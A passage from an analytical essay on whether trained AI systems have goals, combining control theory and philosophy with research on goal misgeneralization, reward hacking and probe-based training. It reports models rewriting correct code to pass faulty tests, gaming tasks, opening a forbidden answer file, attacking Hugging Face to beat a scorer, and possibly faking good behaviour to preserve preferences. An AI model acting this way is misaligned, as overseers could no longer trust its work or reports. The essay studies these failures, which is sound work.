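dm/dt = x², u = N(m)x, where for example N(m) = m sin √m

As *m* increases, *N* swings between positive and negative values, and each swing is larger than the last. As long as there is an error, *m* keeps growing, and the controller keeps moving to a stronger gain or the opposite sign. When it reaches a gain that works, the error shrinks to zero, *m* stops growing and the gain stops changing.

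A short argument shows that it must find such a gain. Multiplying the system's equation by *x* and adding up over time gives

½x² = ½x₀² + c(m − m₀) + b × (area under N from m₀ to m)

where *x₀* and *m₀* are the starting values. The left side can never be negative. But if *m* grew without limit, the area term would swing ever more widely in both directions and outgrow the other terms. Whatever the sign of *b*, the right side would sooner or later become negative, which is impossible. So *m* has to stop growing, and it can do so only if the error goes to zero.

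The error can grow sharply during the search. With *c* = 1, an initial error of 1 and an initial total of 0, the result depends on *b*. If *b* = −1, the controller starts with the right sign, and the error peaks at about 1.5 before it disappears. If *b* = 1, it starts with the wrong sign, and the error reaches about 8.4 before the controller brings it down. Brogliato (1992) calls this violent early behaviour the method's main drawback. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes the same weakness in aircraft control, where the aircraft moves away from the desired path until the controller changes direction.

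In some systems the sign of the feedback does not decide the outcome. Berger and colleagues constructed one in which the effect of the controller's output reverses repeatedly as that output grows. Their controller keeps the error within a band that narrows over time, and responds more strongly as the error nears the edge. If it starts by pushing the wrong way, the push grows until its effect reverses and begins to help. The same controller with its sign reversed also works. Berger and colleagues accept that critics may find the example artificial, but it shows that negative feedback and a shrinking error are different properties in a nonlinear system, and the shrinking error is the one that matters for a goal.

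Neural networks can also learn from a signal that starts with no particular relation to the right direction. *Backpropagation*, the usual way to train a network with several layers, computes the gradient by passing the output error back through the same weights that carried the input forward. Many neuroscientists doubted that brains could do this, because the backward connections would have to copy the forward ones exactly. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) replaced the backward copy with fixed random weights.

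A random signal can help if it points within 90 degrees of the one that backpropagation would send. At the start of training the angle was about 90 degrees, so the random signal was almost useless to the earlier layer. The angle then shrank because the forward weights changed until they partly matched the random ones, but it never reached zero. On a standard handwritten-digit recognition test, the network had an error rate of 2.1%, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. The researchers call the method *feedback alignment*.

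A network with two weights can show how a wrong sign corrects itself. Suppose the input is 1, the correct output is 1, and the network's output is the product *uv*, with *u* starting at 0 and *v* at −0.5. The output is then 0, which is 1 too low. Because *v* is negative, backpropagation would lower *u*. Feedback alignment with a fixed feedback weight of 1 wrongly raises *u*, and the output falls to about −0.19.

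But the method trains *v* in the ordinary way, using the shortfall multiplied by *u*. Now that *u* is positive, *v* rises too. With small steps, v = −0.5 + u²/2 throughout, so *v* becomes positive when *u* passes 1, and from then on the feedback weight has the right sign. Training ends with *u* at about 1.52 and *v* at about 0.66, and their product is 1.

Nussbaum's controller adapts its feedback to the system, whereas a network trained by feedback alignment adapts to the feedback it gets. Both still need some correct information. The controller needs the size of the error, and feedback alignment needs a correct signal at the output of whether the answer was too high or too low. If a bug reversed the shortfall itself, as the 2019 bug reversed the score, *u* would fall without limit and the network would never output 1.

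A system's first response does not reliably show the sign of its feedback. Suppose a coding agent enlarges a cache to make a program faster, sees the program slow down, and then makes the cache smaller. Its first action increased the error, but the agent as a whole was reducing it.

### Holding a variable steady and pushing it up

A regulator has nothing left to correct when the error is zero, but many AI systems learn from a reward that developers want to be as high as possible. *The Mind in the Wheel*, a 2025 series of blog posts on psychology by SlimeMoldTimeMold, argues that this difference matters greatly for safety. It describes people and other animals as collections of regulators, so someone who is warm, fed and rested on a beach is mostly content to stay there. A reward maximiser, it argues, can never have enough and will go on gathering resources for ever. It identifies regulators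 with negative feedback and maximisers with positive feedback, concludes that reward maximisers are always unstable, and recommends building AI from regulators.

The (1 − k) equation shows that maximising and positive feedback are different things. Consider three rewards and a system that climbs each of them by small steps:

- If the reward has a peak, as −½a(w − w\*)² does, climbing it gives next e = (1 − ha)e. This is ordinary negative feedback, although the system is maximising a reward.
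- If the reward rises in a straight line, the system takes equal steps upward and never stops. But if someone knocks it back by 5, it stays 5 behind where it would have been. Deviations neither grow nor shrink, so *k* is 0.
- If the reward is ½aw², each step multiplies *w* by 1 + *ha*. Only here does the system have positive feedback.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long response to the series, calls the distinction between maximising and minimising "kind of irrelevant", because maximising X is the same as minimising −X. He is right about the mathematics, but whether the system can reach its target matters more. For example, a thermostat set to 10,000°F is a regulator by design, but its furnace will never switch off because the room can't get that hot.

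This suggests an experiment in which a trading agent has a million dollars and someone gives it another million. An agent that was trying to keep its wealth at one million should stop trading or even give money away, while one that was trying to get as rich as possible should keep trading. Taking money away would be less informative, because either kind of agent would keep trading.

Byrnes also separates problems such as keeping the right amount of stock in a warehouse, where too much and too little are both bad, from problems such as winning at chess or making a billion dollars, which require planning and creative strategies. He argues that regulators suit the first kind, but that developers want AI that can solve the second kind, and someone will build it even if others build something more modest. This argument is about what people will do and doesn't settle whether the more modest systems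 would be safe.

In a hypothetical from Byrnes, a mob boss has credibly threatened to murder Joe's two children ten years from now. Joe's target is finite, since he only wants both children to be alive after that date. Yet he will try to gather money, befriend the police chief, stay alive himself, and avoid anything that might make him care less. SlimeMoldTimeMold had pointed out that people and animals do not spend all their spare time gaining power, and Byrnes answers that people usually hold back because they want to follow norms and fit in.

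Joe is a convincing counterexample to the claim that regulators have no reason to seek power. He cannot yet measure the error he cares about, so he never gets the signal that would let him stop. A reader of the original post raised a similar problem with SlimeMoldTimeMold's imagined AI, which keeps package delivery times short by making sure nobody sends any packages and would then be content to sleep. The reader replied that the AI might instead take control of as much matter as possible, so that nobody could ever send a package again.

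SlimeMoldTimeMold recognises one way a regulator can cause runaway growth. If a greenhouse AI keeps the *growth rate* at a doubling every week, 100 plants will become about 105 million in 20 weeks. The negative feedback on the growth rate works perfectly, but the number of plants grows exponentially.

Byrnes also doubts that regulation in the brain looks much like a thermostat. Certain neurons involved in hunger become more active when a hormone from an empty stomach reaches them, and less active when signals arrive from a full gut and from fat cells. These neurons affect appetite, body heat and tolerance of pain. He agrees that this is feedback control, but sees no clear setpoint or error signal in it. The second condition, a comparison with a target, may therefore be too strict if it requires a separate part that holds the target, though an observer could still see the system resist disturbances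 without one.

One training run can combine a maximiser with a regulator. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to increase its score and, in some experiments, also held its average distance from the original model at a chosen target. In the cheerfulness task, the target was 10 units. If the distance was 12, the relative error was (12 − 10)/10 = 0.2, and the program multiplied β, the strength of the penalty on distance, by 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.02. This regulates the distance because a stronger penalty makes the model depart less. If the penalty had the wrong sign, the same program would push the model further away whenever the distance exceeded the target.

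### Loops that amplify deviations

A deployment loop can also enlarge a deviation, because a model's earlier outputs become part of what it reads next. *COBALT* (2026) examined this by giving incorrect test cases to language models that write code. The models could change their programs but not the tests, and even recent models often changed their programs to satisfy the incorrect tests. Suppose a correct program adds 20% tax to a price of 100, but a test requires 125. A model that adds a special rule for this price removes the error the test reports but moves further from a correct program. Training on examples with faulty feedback reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

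A model's comments on its own work can have a similar effect. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models, sometimes began to game their tasks after repeatedly reflecting on earlier attempts. Nobody had trained them on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating. Their weights did not change between attempts, so the change in behavior came from the text accumulating in their context.

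Some loops amplify a habit from one model to the next. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more often, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune new models. If 1% of answers mentioned a goblin and each round raised the share by half, it would pass 50% after ten rounds. (These figures are only an illustration.)

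Growth alone is weak evidence of a goal, even though from outside this looks like a system that wants more goblins. A better test is to block the route by which the deviation grows. If developers removed the creatures from the answers they passed on and corrected the reward model's scores, the fixation should fade, whereas a system pursuing goblins would look for another way to bring them back. The same doubt about whether there is a goal applies to the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents may largely have copied one another.

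An experimenter can estimate *k* for a deployment loop without knowing how it works inside, for example by adding false statements to an agent's notes and counting the false statements after each round of work. If the count goes from 8 to 4 to 2, then 1 − *k* is 0.5 and the agent is correcting itself. If it goes from 8 to 12 to 18, then 1 − *k* is 1.5 and the loop is amplifying the error. The experimenter has to check the statements against the facts, because a model that breaks a correct program to satisfy faulty tests, as in *COBALT*, is reducing its error as measured by those tests.

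## What changes when the feedback runs through gradient training

In the simplest cases, the same equation, next e = (1 − k)e, describes both a regulator and gradient descent. But a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, while in gradient descent a training program corrects the model, so the shared equation does not show that a trained model has a goal in the same way that a thermostat does.

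Suppose someone attaches an amplifier that doubles the output of the one-weight network that learned to output 3. If training is still running, the loss rises and the updates lower the weight from 3 to 1.5, which brings the amplified output back to 3. If training has ended, the weight stays at 3 and the output stays at 6. By Powers's test, the training program controls the output but the finished network does not, even though training gave it the right weight.

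### Three loops compared

| | Thermostat | Training loop | Deployment loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Thermostat and furnace | Training program | Model with fixed weights, its tools and its running record |
| What it adjusts | Heat | The model's weights | The next action |
| Feedback signal | Temperature reading | Loss or reward | Tool results, replies, the next screen of a game |
| Target | The setting on the dial | The lowest loss or highest reward | Whatever the prompt or the weights supply, if anything |
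| What decides the sign | The wiring | The update rule and the sign of the reward | How the model has learned to respond to an error |
| When the loop stops | When someone switches it off | When developers stop training | When the task ends |

The training program meets the first condition, since it is a named system with a named output. But the model is what that system acts on, like the room. The model is part of the system only in the deployment loop. Someone who infers "the model pushes towards working software" from "training pushed towards working software" is applying a claim about one system to a different one.

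The training program meets the second condition too, because it measures the loss and moves the weights towards the lowest loss it can reach. This comparison takes place outside the model. When a language model learns to predict text, the loss is not part of the text it reads, so with its current weights it would make the same predictions if nobody computed the loss.

On the third condition, whether the loss falls depends on the update rule, the learning rate and the curvature. These don't determine whether an agent with the finished weights will reduce its own errors as it works. The coding models that damaged correct programs to satisfy faulty tests, for example, presumably came from successful training runs.

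Once training stops, the model has a feedback goal of its own only if a deployment loop itself meets the three conditions. A coding agent that reads test reports can meet them, but an image classifier cannot, because it gets no feedback after it labels a picture. The same weights may therefore qualify as part of an agent but not when they answer a single question. Training still matters, because a reward for finished tasks favours weights that use error messages. But training may supply only that skill, while the target comes from the prompt.

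### A slow loop around a fast one

Ashby doubted that tracing loops could explain complex systems. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine in which one loop adjusts another. It had four units, each with a magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. The further a magnet swung, the more current its unit sent to the others, and this current pushed their magnets. The strength and direction of these connections determined whether the magnets returned to the centre after a push or swung out to their limits.

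Besides this fast loop, each unit had a rotary switch with 25 positions, which set some of the connections to random values. The switch moved only when the magnet strayed too far from the centre, and then it stepped through its positions until the magnet stayed within bounds. Four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When Ashby reversed a connection, the feedback became positive and the magnets ran off, and the switches turned until they reached settings that made the machine stable again.

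In the equation, the slow loop replaces *k* whenever the error gets too large. Suppose the limit is 20 and *k* starts at −0.5. An error of 8 grows to 12, 18 and then 27, which exceeds the limit, so the switch moves. If the new *k* is 2.5, the error keeps growing and the switch moves again. If the next *k* is 0.5, the error shrinks toward zero and *k* stays at 0.5.

Training resembles the slow loop, and an agent at work resembles the fast one. Gradient descent is a far better slow loop than a switch with random settings, because the gradient shows which way to move each weight. If somebody disconnected the switches after the homeostat had settled, the magnets would still return to the centre after a push, so the fast loop would have a target without the slow one. But if a wire were then reversed, the machine would stay unstable, because the switches could no longer correct it.

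Both of the homeostat's loops respond to the position of the magnets, so the slow loop directly checks what the fast loop is doing. A training program, however, checks an agent only through the reward. This difference matters a great deal for AI because the program keeps weights that earn reward, whatever the agent uses to guide its behavior.

### What built a mechanism and what sets it off

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished two kinds of cause that people confuse when they explain behaviour. When a room cools and the furnace lights, the cold is the *triggering* cause. The electrician's work in connecting the thermostat to the furnace is the *structuring* cause, because it explains why cold lights the furnace.

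Reward is a structuring cause of a trained agent's behavior. If a coding agent deletes a failing test, the failure report triggers the deletion, and rewards from months earlier may explain why such a report has that effect. "It deleted the test because deleting tests earned reward" can be a true account of how the behavior arose without explaining what the agent is now trying to do.

Dretske thought learning could give an animal reasons of its own. If learning connects a brain state to movement because that state indicates that food is near, he would count the nearness of food as the animal's own reason for moving. A thermostat has no reasons of its own, since its wiring reflects the reasons of the electrician who installed it. A trained network looks more like the animal, because nobody wired its inner states to its actions by hand. Developers chose the reward, but this doesn't disqualify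 the network, just as a rat isn't disqualified because a psychologist hands out its food.

However, a state usually indicates several things at once. In mazes where every door is red, a state that indicates doors also indicates red things, and training recruits it in the same way whichever description we use.

Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, explain functions by selection. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped earlier animals survive and so explains why hearts still exist. Justin Garson extends this *selected-effects* account to selection within a single lifetime, for example among brain connections that persist or disappear depending on what they do.

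Whether gradient descent counts as selection is debatable, because it modifies a single set of weights instead of choosing among competing sets. Reinforcement learning comes closer, because the program samples several attempts and makes the successful ones more likely, but even there the mechanisms that produced the attempts don't compete. If we use "selection" loosely enough to include training, then training gives parts of a model functions. Unlike the feedback accounts of 1943, an account based on functions can explain how a system pursues a goal that is absent. A salmon's homing mechanism, for example, keeps its function even when the stream has dried up.

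Something can have a function without pursuing a goal, as a heart does. An agent's memorised list of turns may have the function of getting it to the door, but the agent will walk into a wall if someone moves the maze. Unlike predictions of a model's behaviour, functions also depend on the model's history. If a random number generator happened to produce an exact copy of a trained model's weights, the copy would have no functions on this account, even though it would behave exactly as the original does.

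### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated what training rewards from what the agent pursues. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps.

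The reward measured what the researchers wanted, the updates increased it, and training produced an agent that reliably reached the coin. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

The raw success rate understates the problem, because an agent that ignores the coin will still sometimes get it by accident. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and it got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

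Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with ten training runs, testing each on 1,000 episodes, and added a neat check. They made the coin invisible. The agents that had trained with the coin at the end earned almost the same reward as when they could see it. This is the step in Powers's test where the experimenter covers the sensor. Covering it made no difference, so the agents weren't steering by the coin. (In the original experiment, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than if they had ignored it completely, so it may have had a weak pull.)

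"Run to the end" could still mean "go right" or "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one the agent could pass through. In all 114 cases where it reached this wall, the agent kept going right and passed through it.

The agent combined an actor with a critic. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions of future reward were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, peaking just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. So although the reward was for the coin, the critic had learned to predict reward near the wall, and the actor had learned to go right. In every training level, going right led to both the wall and the coin.

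A calculation with two weights shows how training can converge perfectly on the wrong thing. Let a network's output be *a* times the coin signal plus *b* times the end-of-level signal, and let the right output be 1. Suppose that the end of the level is easier to see, so that its signal is 3 where the coin's is 1. In training the two always appear together, and the error is zero whenever

a + 3b = 1

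Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Each weight's update is proportional to its signal, so *b* grows three times as fast as *a*. If both start at zero, training ends with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3. The end of the level then contributes 0.9 of the output and the coin 0.1. The loss is zero, so further training on the same levels would not change the weights.

If a few levels show a coin without the end (correct output 1) and the end without a coin (correct output 0), only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives zero error. The share of such levels affects how long training takes but not where it ends up. Real networks are much more complicated, but they behaved similarly. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went for coins throughout it.

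On the selected-effects account, the function of running right is still to get coins, because training kept the behavior for that reason. This describes the training well, but it would lead an observer to expect the agent to turn back for a coin it had missed.

It is unclear whether "go right" counts as a goal by the standards of control theory. The agent corrects for obstacles, but it has no position at which the error would be zero, and it did not stop at the wall. A second experiment by Langosco and colleagues gives a clearer case. A simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner, by a different route in each maze. A corner is a place the mouse can reach, so the deployment loop plausibly has its own target, different from the one that training rewarded. Nobody reports pushing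 the mouse off its route, which would settle whether it corrects for errors. When the researchers varied the position of the cheese within a region around the corner, the mouse kept navigating by location until the region was quite large.

Training can also lead an agent to pursue a means for its own sake. In another of their mazes, agents used keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key led to more reward. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. GPT-OSS-20B's detours for useless keys look similar, although no one knows what in its training produced them.

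### A reward in plain view

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that also went wrong, even though it could still see its reward after training. It had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed each time. It earned reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one, and it could observe its most recent reward. In training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it.

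The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it, losing reward at each sphere, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. The agent observed its reward but did not use it as feedback, since it did not change course when the reward fell. The expert had always been right during training, so the agent had little chance to learn to stop following when its reward fell.

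The agent still navigated the obstacles well, so its skills were intact. By contrast, when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. They reserve the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where a model keeps the abilities that the intended goal requires but uses them for something else. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why this distinction matters in practice. If an agent plans with a learned model of the world and a learned estimate of reward, and the reward estimate is biased, then improving the world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong goal.

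The problem can also arise without gradient training. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten example dialogues in which it worked out sums such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown numbers. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The model's weights never changed, but the examples in the prompt fitted both "ask for what you need" and "ask something first".

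### What does training pass on?

Researchers agree that the training objective and the learned goal can differ. They disagree about what kind of thing training produces.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on networks that search through options and rank them by an objective of their own. One of their arguments was that search algorithms are simple and compact, and that training favours simple solutions. *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, an unfinished post, objects that search needs a loop, while a standard language model uses each weight only once on the way from input to output. To evaluate ten options in turn, it would need ten copies of the evaluation in different layers, which would not be compact. This is a good point about a single pass through the network, but it is weaker for a model that writes out its reasoning, because the model reuses the same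 weights for every word and can carry out the loop in writing. The experiments with coins and cheese do not bear on this dispute because, as Langosco and colleagues point out, an agent can pursue the wrong goal without any search inside it.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes a different assumption, that agents trained on reward will come to want reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. An agent rewarded for eating pizza would qualify only if it reliably chose the reward signal over the pizza. Turner argues that training does not generally produce such agents, because reward acts on the weights and strengthens whatever computations led to it. In Dretske's terms, reward is a structuring cause that people mistake for the agent's goal.

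This fits CoinRun and the anti-expert well. But *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner narrowed the disagreement in 2023 by adding a note that limits the essay to methods that make rewarded actions more likely without building a model of the world. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and picks the best does use something like reward as it runs, but its predictions may be wrong, as the CoinRun critic's were.

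Language models are a harder case because they are trained on text about rewards, tests and scoring programs, and can reason about them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face while trying to get past a scorer pursued a score over the task, but that score came from an evaluation and was not the signal that updates the weights. Likewise, a model that hard-codes the answers to a test may be trying to pass the test rather than to get reward.

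*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, offers a way to compare such possibilities. Its principle is that one should expect an AI to have motivations that lead to behaviour that causes those motivations to be selected. In CoinRun, a wish to stay at the left of the level would not survive training. A wish for coins, a wish to go right and a wish for reward would all survive, because all three lead to the same behaviour there. A wish for something else entirely would also survive if the model behaved well during training in order to preserve its preferences.

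The principle rules out some candidate motivations but leaves more than one. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, accepts that almost identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. It adds that the model leaves out an important influence, the conclusions an AI reaches when it reflects on its own motivations. Choosing among the remaining candidates also requires knowing which are easier to learn, and no general theory predicts that yet.

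All these views assume that there is a fairly definite goal to be passed on. Joe Carlsmith questions this in *Scheming AIs* by contrasting "clean" with "messy" goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the system's other abilities, so training could replace it and leave them alone. In a messy one, the apparent goal comes from many local habits and impulses, like those of a person who doesn't want a biscuit until they walk past the jar. If a model is messy, there may be no single answer to which goal training gave it. Carlsmith also describes a cautious position that makes no claim about goals: "It's a policy. It gets high reward on the training distribution." A training record alone can support this position, but Carlsmith notes that most arguments about dangerous AI depend on stronger assumptions.

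### Changing what a reward teaches

If a model could learn several lessons from the same reward, developers may be able to choose which one it learns by changing something other than the task. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tried this at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. They trained a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target and told the model not to open a file that held the exact number. The model earned a reward of 1 for solving a puzzle on the first attempt, 0.9 for solving it on the second, and nothing for failing.

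The reward did not depend on whether the model had opened the file. Under ordinary training, the share of runs in which the model opened it rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and the model stopped producing honest solutions.

The researchers then used a probe to read, from the model's activations, how strongly each run showed signs of a forbidden action. They compared 32 runs at a time and subtracted a penalty from the reward. At full strength, with *s* for the number of standard deviations by which a run's reading exceeded the average,

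adjusted reward = reward − 0.4s

A successful run with a reading one standard deviation above average received a reward of 0.6, while an equally successful run one standard deviation below average received 1.4. Peeking nearly disappeared within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without peeking. When the researchers subtracted a reading along a random direction in the activations, the model learned to peek as before. Discarding the runs in which the model peeked worked in only one of three attempts.

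The effects of training on the number puzzles carried over to chess puzzles, which none of these models had trained on. The best move was in a forbidden file. The original model opened that file in 30% of puzzles, the model from ordinary training in 99%, and the models trained with the penalty in at most 0.4%. The models had evidently learned something more general than how to treat one particular file.

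Fel and colleagues describe the result as solving "for the right reasons", which may be too generous. The target in their number puzzles was always the lowest value in the interval, and an honest model could earn full reward by learning this. Like the coin beside the wall, this is a regularity that held throughout training. Testing the model on an interval with the target in the middle would show how much it relies on that regularity.

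With the penalty, training also pushes down the probe's reading. In one version, the updates could lower the reading directly as well as by changing what the model did. The original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden actions fell from 98% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. A newly fitted probe still reached 97% to 98%, so the information had moved rather than disappeared. Booth (2026) reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

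Developers can also leave the reward alone and change the prompt. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, and remove it when people use the model. A small calculation shows how this could work. Let *p* be the probability that a model peeks. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update changes the tendency to peek (strictly, the logarithm of the odds) in proportion to

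p(1 − p) × extra reward for peeking

If the model peeks 15% of the time, the first factor is 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.13. If the prompt permits peeking and the model peeks 99% of the time, the factor is about 0.01, so the same reward changes the weights about a thirteenth as much. The instruction already produces the peeking, which leaves little for training to add. If the instruction acts as a separate influence on the model's behavior, removing it should return peeking to near 15%. The model will also have learned little about solving the puzzles honestly.

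Marks and colleagues view training as selecting and refining a character for the assistant, which suggests another reason why the prompt's wording might matter. Opening a file is evidence of a dishonest character if the file is forbidden, but not if the prompt allows it.

Fel and colleagues tested inoculation prompting against sycophancy, the habit of giving in when a user objects to a correct answer. They trained the language model OLMo 3 to prefer one answer in each of a set of pairs. Inoculation prompting reduced sycophancy only to the extent that it also reduced what the model learned from the pairs, so a lower learning rate would have done about as well. Filtering the data had the same weakness. They also tried penalizing how much the model's preference depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This kept sycophancy down without reducing what the model learned from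 the pairs.

The likely reason is that the data contained hardly any sycophancy to account for. A language model judge found it in less than 1% of the answers. But most of the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic. OLMo 3 may have picked up this difference from the pairs as a whole. If so, reading the training examples one by one would not have revealed what OLMo 3 learned from them.

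### What carries over, and what happens when training never stops

Only the first of the three control conditions applies to a trained model as easily as to a thermostat, because anyone can name a system and an output. The measured signal, target, sign and gain belong to the training program and explain why the loss fell. The second and third conditions fail for a model that receives no feedback from its surroundings. For an agent, they have to be tested again, using the agent's own errors. A training record helps to choose what to test because it rules out goals that would have done badly in training, but it cannot show that the agent compares anything with its developers' intended target.

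This assumes that training ends. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the success metric by which a learner improves from the target states it steers towards, and notes that a training cut-off separates the two processes. In people, and in models whose weights keep changing in use, both processes run at once. Such a model and the program that updates it can together meet all three conditions for the training objective during use. The claim must therefore specify both the system and the time it refers to. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly pointed out that, with continuous selection, one must specify the moment in deployment at which one wants to predict behaviour.

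Developers can tell the two loops apart by changing what earns reward within a session and checking whether the agent adjusts before the next weight update.

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that never stopped learning. It lived on a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten trees and earned 1 for each tree it chopped down. With *n* trees standing, the chance that a new one would appear at each step was

0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11)

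which is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one. With none left, it was one in a million. The best policy is therefore to chop less when trees are scarce.

At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. "Chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" earned the same rewards, and the agent learned something close to the second. It then cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it was working in, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually the updates trained it to leave the last few trees standing, and both the trees and the reward recovered.

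Over the whole run, the agent and its updating program reduced their error. Midway through, however, the agent was competently destroying the trees it depended on, and the feedback arrived only after the damage. The recovery also relied on that one-in-a-million chance. With the chance set to zero, the trees never came back, and the agent had no reward left to learn from.

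## Whether a goal explains more than a simpler description

Partway through its training, the tree-chopping agent behaved as if it wanted to chop trees as fast as possible. One could also say that it wanted to chop exactly the trees it chopped, when it chopped them. Both descriptions fit its past behavior, but only the first helps predict what it would do in a new forest.

### Every behaviour maximises something

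A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible state or history of the world, with higher numbers for preferred ones. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a superintelligent system would act as if it maximised such a function, because inconsistent preferences would let others exploit it. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the item they started with and less money.

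Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this conclusion tells us very little, because every behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches achieves the highest possible utility if we assign 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. The same method works for a brick, or for a model that outputs random words. Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the system has one.

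Suppose an agent takes 20 steps through a maze of 64 squares, choosing among four directions at each step. Specifying its path among the 4²⁰ possible ones takes 40 bits, and so does specifying a utility function tailored to that path. If the maze has only one route between any two squares, "it is taking the shortest route to square 37" also determines all 20 steps, and naming one of 64 squares takes only 6 bits. This description requires a map and a way of planning routes as well, but these work for any destination. Unlike the tailored function, the shorter description can also be used to predict the agent's path from a different starting square.

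### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, we work from the laws of physics and what the system is made of. In the *design stance*, we assume that the parts work as designed, as most people do when they set an alarm clock. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent and work out what it should do, given its beliefs and desires.

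We can take the intentional stance towards anything, but Dennett thought it justified only when it predicts better, or with less effort, than the alternatives. This answers Shah's objection, because a utility function tailored to fit a list of moves never predicts better than the list itself.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but saying that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case because its goal and its switching rule are about equally simple to state. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, includes a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

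That description is short partly because it leaves out how to find good Go moves, which a person must be able to do to predict the network's next move from its goal. A beginner can predict only that the network will probably win. A goal can therefore help predict outcomes without helping much to predict individual steps, and a claim about a goal should specify which it is meant to predict.

### Weighing agents against devices

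Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a *device* when they describe it by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* when they describe it by what it optimises. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move based on the direction of its last move and what lies in front of it. Four directions and six kinds of square make 24 situations, and a rule assigns one of four moves to each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a wrong move. They calculated the probability of a path under the device description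 by averaging over all the devices, including unreliable ones, and under the agent description by averaging over all the agents.

In the results below, each score is minus the natural logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower score means a better prediction. If two scores differ by *x*, the odds are eˣ to 1 in favor of the lower one.

| What the triangle did | Score as device | Score as agent | Odds |
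|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

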